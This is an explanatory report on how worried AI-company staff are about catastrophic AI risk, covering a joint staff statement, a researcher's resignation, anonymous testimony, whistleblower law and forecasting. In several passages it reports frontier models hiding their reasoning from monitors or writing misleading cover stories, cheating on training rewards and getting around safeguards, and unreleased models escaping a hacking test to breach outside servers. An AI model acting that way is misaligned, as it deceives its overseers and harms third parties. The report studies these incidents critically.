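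The 96% of staff who didn't sign the statement don't necessarily disagree with it, because people can agree without adding their names. The share who signed would be 4% if 60% of staff agreed and one in fifteen of them signed, or if 5% agreed and four-fifths of them signed. We can't tell from the list which of these is closer to the truth.

Someone who agreed with the statement might not have signed it for many reasons. Some people presumably never saw it before the launch, and others dislike open letters or worry about speaking for their employer, even with an anonymous option. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, since far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. The organisers were collecting support, so they had no reason to count people who read the statement and rejected it.

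If the signatures are genuine, at least about a tenth of Anthropic's staff and several hundred people at its rivals support building the tools. Most of them said so under their own names, so it isn't generally true that staff voice concern only in private.

### From "not yet dangerous" to "insane and suicidal"

The 70 comments on the launch-day list reveal much disagreement that the shared wording does not show. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the point when AI builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought governments might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown in the near future, or an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown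 soon.

Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager on Anthropic's operations staff, wrote that companies are trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control, which she called "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Others who signed the same text held much milder views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was advancing at a dangerous pace yet, though he thought automated research might change that. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, but that a catastrophe was likely enough to prepare for. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

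Several signers were at least as worried about the remedy as about the risks of AI. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and was wary of any government using such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into too few hands. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors continued.

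These differences would matter in any negotiation. Gao and Clyde would probably want to use the tools as soon as they existed. Hadfield would wait for evidence that AI research had sped up, and Moore would insist that other countries join first. All four could support funding research into how to verify a slowdown, but they might disagree as soon as someone proposed a date for the slowdown itself.

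Some of the most useful comments describe changes in the speaker's own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that his team's progress has become significantly faster. He is not sure where this will end. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote his own code a year earlier, but now gives Claude high-level instructions and lets it run the experiments. These first-hand accounts describe AI speeding up research, but they do not show that the next step, AI research with almost no human input, is close, and Cloud calls it only a possibility.

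A few people said they had mixed feelings about their own jobs. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his employer was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder. Neither said he planned to stop working on AI.

Many comments suggest that staff see the situation as an assurance game. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, and in both China and the United States, know that all the others also want to slow down. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." These comments sincerely express what the writers think should happen, but they are weaker evidence of what their companies would do, since most of the writers do not set company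 policy.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the replies to it

Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company. He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

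Coxon claimed that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was not marketing. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced this passage. It is probably the clearest claim by a named insider that staff hide their concern, but it is second-hand, and Coxon did not name the people he had heard or say how many there were.

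He criticised both of his employers. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic staff, he said, understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work.

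Coxon gave more detail the next day in an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that colleagues sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

His finances make it harder to dismiss the warning as hype. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, so he gave up his entire stake by leaving two months before that. He still owned shares in OpenAI and could gain if AI seemed more powerful, but publicly accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility was unlikely to raise its value. His sacrifice shows that he meant what he said, but not that he was right about the risk or about what his colleagues believe.

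Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then backed him on X. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

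Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI *could* kill everyone, which someone who thinks the chance is 1% could agree with. He gave the estimate of more than 10% as his personal view, and his post doesn't show how many people at Anthropic share it.

Nolan observed that Hubinger's figure was close to the 10% that the typical researcher gave in the 2022 AI Impacts survey when asked about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than this comparison suggests, because the survey question had no ten-year deadline and also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

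Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the most power over the companies are also the most worried. Many *Pacing the Frontier* signers are senior, which fits his claim, but that could also be because the organisers focused on senior staff. No published survey breaks down staff opinion by seniority.

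Hubinger and Marks both work on alignment, a field that attracts people who already fear losing control of AI. Coxon came from research on training models, so his concern is harder to explain this way. But all three worked at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. Their posts are good evidence of their own beliefs, but much weaker evidence of what "the people building AI" believe in general.

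All three had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The July list did not show that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, or that Hadfield, another signer, thought the current pace was not yet dangerous.

The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that Coxon's thread received more than 150 million views and that senior scientists at rival labs had supported the claim that AI could threaten humanity. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this one spread when so many others had not. This may be partly because Hubinger, who kept his job, publicly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said his support made the warning "vastly more explosive".

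Senior people at OpenAI had spoken out just before Coxon did. Pachocki wrote in a blog post on 6 September that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky, and he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. The post went well beyond the statement he had signed in July. Altman had also said in July, after the hacking incident, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". These statements are fairly alarming even if executives soften their language for the press, as Coxon claimed.

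### Staff who think the danger overstated

It is much harder to find current staff who argue under their own names that the danger is overstated. The nearest examples are mostly people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* with reservations. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, for instance, told followers who want faster progress that she was "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to make sure a pause did not last forever. She still thought coordination could reduce the chance of an unlikely disaster.

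Zuckerberg, the most powerful insider to publicly emphasise a different danger, argued in July that the main threat was a few institutions controlling superintelligence, and that the answer was to give it to more people. If he is right, a coordinated slowdown run by a few governments and companies could make matters worse. But someone can fear both concentrated power and loss of control, as Drago's comment shows.

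Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. He was the best-known sceptic inside a large AI company until he left Meta in late 2025.

Few staff have publicly expressed scepticism about catastrophic risks, but more may hold that view. In Field's small survey, industry researchers were more likely than academics or safety researchers to say that people overstate these risks. Staff who think so have less reason to speak publicly, since journalists rarely report that an engineer is calm about their job and nobody has organised a statement for them to sign. At Anthropic, they would also be contradicting their chief executive.

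## What do staff say anonymously, and what keeps them quiet?

The most detailed anonymous testimony so far comes from an Axios investigation of 24 November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). It reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The investigation drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies.

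### What the sources told Axios

According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because more capable models find more ways to earn a high score by cheating, including getting around safeguards. Researchers have monitored models by reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but they told Axios that the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safeguards would then stop working.

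Staff were debating three options:

1. Keep future frontier models for internal use only.
2. Keep the models inside the company, but sell narrower products based on them, for example for science or mathematics.
3. Stop training new models.

Keeping a model internal would stop customers from misusing it, but wouldn't stop it from escaping while staff were using it. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The strongest models could also keep speeding up AI research inside the companies, which worried the signers of the July statement. Narrower products have the same weaknesses. Only the third option deals with both problems, but even then the companies would have the models they had already trained.

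Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that staff have these fears. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

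With this many sources, Axios is unlikely to have mistaken one unhappy team for a company-wide argument. But Axios gives no number for "many employees". Anthropic and OpenAI have at least 10,000 staff between them, so two dozen people would be about 0.2% of the total even if all of them worked there, and Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. A reporter could find two dozen staff who thought the strongest models unsafe to release whether 10% of staff held that view (at least 1,000 people) or only 1% did (at least 100).

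The sources were not a random sample either. Frightened staff have more reason to risk talking to a journalist than contented ones, and someone losing an argument at work may want outside pressure. The sources also disagreed. The models were "too powerful to ever release" according to the headline, but some insiders thought the problem was fixable.

Earlier reporting also described concern among AI company staff. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts at several companies quitting or going public in February. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who said there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" after the Hugging Face hack. These reports came from the same outlet and may share sources, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

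### Contracts, shares and careers

A confidentiality agreement stops employees from revealing what they learn at work, while a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. An engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call a former employer reckless, but can't describe the test result that led to that opinion.

Employees who own shares have more money to lose by breaking these agreements. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, they can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company arranges or permits, so the company has power over them even after they leave.

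OpenAI's exit agreements became a public scandal in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and so risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. The agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed, so staff had difficulty finding out how many former colleagues had signed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

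In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
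2. Current and former staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Companies would support open criticism and let staff discuss risks publicly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

By then, OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested equity, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in some severance agreements, said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These changes met much of the first principle. The fourth principle would require far more of a company, which would have to let employees decide when internal channels had failed.

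The four current OpenAI employees who signed that letter did so anonymously. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist and many of its other staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name. The earlier letter was riskier to sign because it accused employers of silencing people, while *Pacing the Frontier* made a request of the government that OpenAI endorsed. Even so, signing a public warning about AI had clearly become much easier.

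Better exit agreements don't protect current staff from being fired. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company. It may be especially discouraging for people who train frontier models, because few other companies do that work.

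Even employees who are free to criticise their company can't freely share its trade secrets. The most useful evidence about an unreleased model, such as how it was trained or how it got past a monitor, is also what a rival would most like to know. US law lets employees give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report suspected lawbreaking, but not to a newspaper.

### A danger that breaks no law

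The example of Ruth, the invented engineer who trains models and sees a 10% chance that humans will lose control of AI, can help show what the law protects. Suppose she works in San Francisco for a large frontier company. She comes to believe that the company's next model can hide its reasoning from monitors, and she learns that managers plan to let the model run thousands of experiments unattended. The company is following its published safety rules and has broken no law.

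California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. It does not help Ruth, because she has nothing illegal to report.

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, might protect her. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that if Ruth found her company had skipped a test promised in its plan, any employee could report this as a breach of the law.

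Since the company has kept to its plan, Ruth's protection depends on her job. When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects employees who warn about it only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A colleague who tests models for signs of deception would probably qualify. Ruth might not, because she trains models, and no court appears to have settled how widely the phrase applies. Contractors do not qualify. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but lawmakers removed them, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that critics complained late amendments had weakened the law.

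If Ruth's job does qualify, SB 53 covers her warning only if the danger is of a certain kind and size. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Ruth's fear fits the last category, but it would be hard for her to show that a model that has not yet escaped could kill more than 50 people. If she feared that a criminal would direct the model to attack a hospital, SB 53 would not cover her warning, however many people might die.

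Ruth would also have to choose whom to tell. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not enforce a contract that stops a qualifying employee from making such a report, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If she posted her warning on X instead, the law would not explicitly protect her, even if the danger were imminent.

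She could use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update her every month on its investigation and share reports with its directors at least quarterly. That makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint. But if only a dozen people knew about the experiments, her managers could probably guess that she wrote it, and LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying to identify her.

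If the company dismissed Ruth for a protected report, the state could fine it up to $10,000, or 0.002% of $500 million. Her lawsuit would probably be a bigger threat to the company. If she showed that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. That partly solves the problem of proving retaliation, though she might still spend years in court.

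The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would help Ruth more. It would cover any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths and would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their jobs. Ruth could report a danger to a regulator, the Justice Department, a member of Congress or her manager. If she won a retaliation case, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, as well as compensation. The company could not make her sign away these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration first. The bill does not specifically address lost shares, which could be worth more to her than her salary.

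Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with five co-sponsors from both parties in May 2025. In June 2026 it was still in a Senate committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections. The amendment and the draft were still proposals in August. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that even Grassley's bill may not protect evaluators contracted to test models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

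If Ruth worked in Paris, she would be covered by the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. It protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, set August 2026 as the date for adding breaches of its own rules. Ruth would need to report a breach, not just a dangerous plan, but she could argue that letting an unreliable model run unattended breaks the Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks. The directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of the rules without strictly breaking them. Unlike SB 53, it can protect someone who goes public, if official reports have brought no proper response or the danger to the public is imminent.

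| Law | Protects a warning about a lawful danger? | Who can use it? | Protects going public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No | Employees | No | In force |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Employees responsible for managing the relevant risks | Not explicitly | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the response inadequate | Current and former employees and contractors | No | Proposed |
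| EU directive | Only if the conduct breaks EU rules or defeats their purpose | Workers, including contractors and former staff | In some cases | In force |

### Why it matters who else has spoken

People may also stay quiet because they think they are alone. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views under social pressure. An example is an employee who expects a disaster but tells colleagues that everything is fine. An employee who just keeps quiet is not quite lying, but colleagues may still wrongly conclude that the employee isn't worried.

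When people wait for others to speak first, a view that everybody shares can stay hidden. Suppose ten colleagues all think their company is moving too fast. The first will say so regardless, the second will speak after one other person has, the third after two others have, and so on. Once the first speaks, all ten eventually do. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first, even though all ten are as worried as before. Silence at a lab is therefore weak evidence that staff are calm, and a sudden burst of warnings does not show that they have changed their minds.

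A joint statement helps because nobody has to go first. *Pacing the Frontier* had most of its signatures before any were published. Two worried researchers at rival labs might each have heard that the other is worried without knowing whether the other has heard the same about them. Signing a list that everyone in the industry can read makes their concern common knowledge, which private conversations cannot do. This was John Schulman's reason for signing. In an assurance game, common knowledge could matter more than persuading anyone new.

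But Schulman wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination. It is now common knowledge that many staff want the option of a slowdown, but not that they would accept one next year.

Nearly a quarter of the signatures at launch were anonymous. These contribute less to common knowledge because colleagues can't tell who signed, but they are fairly good evidence of private concern. The anonymous signers agreed with a mild text that two of the largest labs endorsed, and still did not want their names on it. Some may have feared their employer, while others may have wanted to avoid attention online.

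Social pressure can also make people seem more worried than they are, for example if they sign a statement only because their chief executive has. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believed the signers he knew were all sincere, and that he had signed because he agreed with the statement. His account is useful evidence about the people he knows, but more than a thousand people signed, and he can't vouch for them all.

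Researchers could use a list experiment to measure how much staff conceal. They would show four harmless statements to half of a random sample of staff, and the same four plus "my company should stop training more powerful models" to the other half. Each person would say only how many statements they agreed with. If the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.3, the researchers could estimate that about 30% of staff agree with the added statement, without anyone having to say so directly. They could then compare that figure with the share who agree with it under their own names. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment at a frontier company.

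### Do staff still worry more than they say?

The claim was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because executives and senior researchers have since said publicly much of what staff used to say in private. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

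Even the central technical fear in the November investigation was already public. In September, Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". According to Nolan, Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". An anonymous source who says the same thing is further evidence that others agree, but does not reveal a hidden opinion.

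The anonymous sources added details about unreleased models and criticism of their own bosses. Confidentiality explains why they withheld their names when giving those details, since an employee can describe a general danger in public but not the results of a secret test. Current employees publicly criticise "the race", the lack of regulation and the industry as a whole, and some admit that their company has no adequate plan. Far fewer say under their own names that their chief executive would put profit first. Jacob Coxon accused both of his employers of acting irresponsibly, but only as he was leaving the second.

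No one has yet tested Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. Amodei and Altman may be more frightened than they sound, but they have given public warnings, so they have less to hide than an outsider would have guessed in 2024. Staff in less prominent jobs may have more to hide, particularly at xAI, which had no signers on the launch-day list, and at Meta, whose chief executive publicly emphasises a different danger.

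## Are insiders worried because of what they know?

Some AI company staff are clearly frightened, and they see models and test results that outsiders don't. Those results may have caused the fear, but a company can also end up with worried staff because it hired people who were already worried, or because colleagues influence each other. The company may even gain from a reputation for dangerous technology. How seriously outsiders should take insiders' fear depends partly on what caused it.

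### What each explanation predicts

If staff are worried because they have better information, they should become more worried after surprising results, and those with the most access should be the most worried. Outsiders should also become more worried once they see the same evidence.

AI company staff may have been worried before they took the job, and differences in who joins can make a lab's staff much more worried than the field as a whole. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 qualified engineers are very worried about AI, and that 10% of them join a lab known for its interest in safety, compared with 2% of the others. The lab gets 5 very worried engineers and 19 others, so 21% of its engineers are very worried, compared with 5% in the whole field, before any of them has learned anything at work. This probably explains part of the concern at Anthropic. Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and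 Chris Olah, co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before they started the company.

If colleagues make each other worried, people should become more worried the longer they stay, whatever they work on. People may also influence each other outside the office. Understanding AI, a newsletter, described a conference in Berkeley, California, where many people were "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AI will soon match humans. Fewer attendees thought AI was useless. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, ran a role-playing exercise there. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself. Someone who hears the same argument from ten friends may treat it as ten separate reasons, even if all ten friends read the same report.

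If a company's warnings serve its interests, we would expect them to come when it needs money or influence, emphasise how powerful its products are, and recommend rules that would be harder for its competitors to follow.

Money can also have the opposite effect. Staff own shares that could lose value if a regulator stopped their company from training models, and few people like to think that their well-paid job endangers others. If this bias is the strongest, staff probably worry less than the evidence warrants, and speak more freely after they sell their shares or leave the company.

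Some well-known testimony fits nearly all of these explanations. Samuel Marks wrote that the most senior Anthropic staff are the most concerned. They probably see the most evidence, but many of them also joined early because they were worried, have spent years among worried colleagues and own a lot of shares. In the UCL survey, industry and academic researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk, but few of the industry researchers worked at frontier labs, so the survey doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations either.

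A lab could learn more by asking new recruits about AI risk on their first day and again every year. It could also compare staff who have seen an unreleased model's results with similar staff who have not. No lab appears to have published either comparison. The next best approach is to look at what staff knew before everyone else.

### What staff could see first

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied staff surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models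 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The factor of two is a rough estimate. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

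Even so, the estimate surprised well-informed outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Once Anthropic's internal models are included, people can no longer argue, as they could from public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in April, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but did not work on this project or see the redacted evidence.

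Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should have taken insiders' warnings seriously without seeing the secret information behind them, because insiders had been saying loudly that it was alarming. People outside Anthropic became more worried once they saw some of the same evidence, which supports the better-information explanation. But Cotra and Mowshowitz were worried about AI long before November, so their reactions don't show how a sceptic would respond.

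Staff are less reliable when they estimate how much AI helps them personally. After an Anthropic survey suggested that Mythos had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

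By November, Anthropic staff were informally estimating that AI made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra shows that this could be consistent with METR's factor of two. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. If work and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in work must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times.

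This calculation depends heavily on the factor of two. On the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would require researchers to work only about three times as fast, before allowing for harder ideas. The staff's estimate of 12 would then look far too high.

The Hugging Face incident is a more concrete example of staff knowing about a danger first. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. They reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, as well as systems at other organisations and some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified, and attributes it mainly to a research model used only inside the company. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem, but later concluded that the models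 had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Some OpenAI staff knew things about the company's agents that ordinary ChatGPT users could not have known. A team inside OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission about two months before the public learned about the incident on 21 July, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using methods that nobody intended.

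Two employees had also emailed senior executives months before the breach, warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

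Their warning is better evidence than a general prediction of disaster, because they identified a particular weakness before it caused harm. But journalists look for warnings that came true, and nobody has counted the ones that did not. Not everyone with access to information worried. The staff who dealt with the June alarm decided the test could continue.

### Who has predicted AI progress best

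More information helps only if people judge it well. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. They could not all have been right, so their credentials were a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust.

AI company leaders have recently forecast AI progress fairly well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd found that people would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever leaders predicted within six months would take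 six to 18 months.

Todd also scored his own predictions. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing chief executives' hype. The figures he gave then for AI's abilities by the end of 2026 have proved too cautious.

Other scorecards are less favorable to insiders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by August and marked four wrong. The four included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, a year after the latest date Amodei had given.

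Lifland and Kokotajlo, who are among the most worried forecasters, predicted faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. However, Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate puts the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of their timeline.

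Company leaders also have an advantage in forecasting AI because they know which models they have already trained and decide what to train next. They are partly predicting their own plans, so this advantage has little to do with good judgement. Knowing those plans doesn't tell them whether a future model will turn against people.

A good record of predicting AI capabilities is therefore only weak evidence that someone is right about catastrophe. For people to lose control of AI disastrously, the AI must be very capable and pursue harmful goals, and people must fail to stop it. Suppose two engineers have equally good records on capabilities, and both see a 90% chance of superhuman AI by 2035. One thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI would pursue harmful goals and a 50% chance that people would then fail to stop it, which makes the chance of catastrophe 22.5%. The other puts each of those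 two chances at 10%, which makes it 0.9%. The first estimate is 25 times the second, and the engineers' records don't help us choose between them.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes about capabilities, because new models come out every few months, but they can't practise predicting human extinction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a similar problem with AI systems that now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is unclear how much worse these systems do on unusual questions, and the same is true of people.

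People can worry about the pace of AI without worrying about current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Capability forecasts still matter to the argument about risk. Many people felt safe because they assumed powerful AI was decades away, and they now need a different reason to feel safe. Smaller accidents also provide some evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. People who had predicted that labs would struggle to contain their agents were right, but that is a much smaller claim than a prediction of human extinction.

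### Are the warnings marketing?

The marketing charge could be true even if researchers are completely sincere, because their company can choose which of their beliefs to publicise. To an investor, a model too dangerous to release is also more powerful than anything on sale, and AI that speeds up AI research suggests a lead that competitors may never close. METR's assessment could have helped Anthropic in this way, because investors heard that progress had doubled, while the redactions stopped competitors from learning how and critics from checking the evidence.

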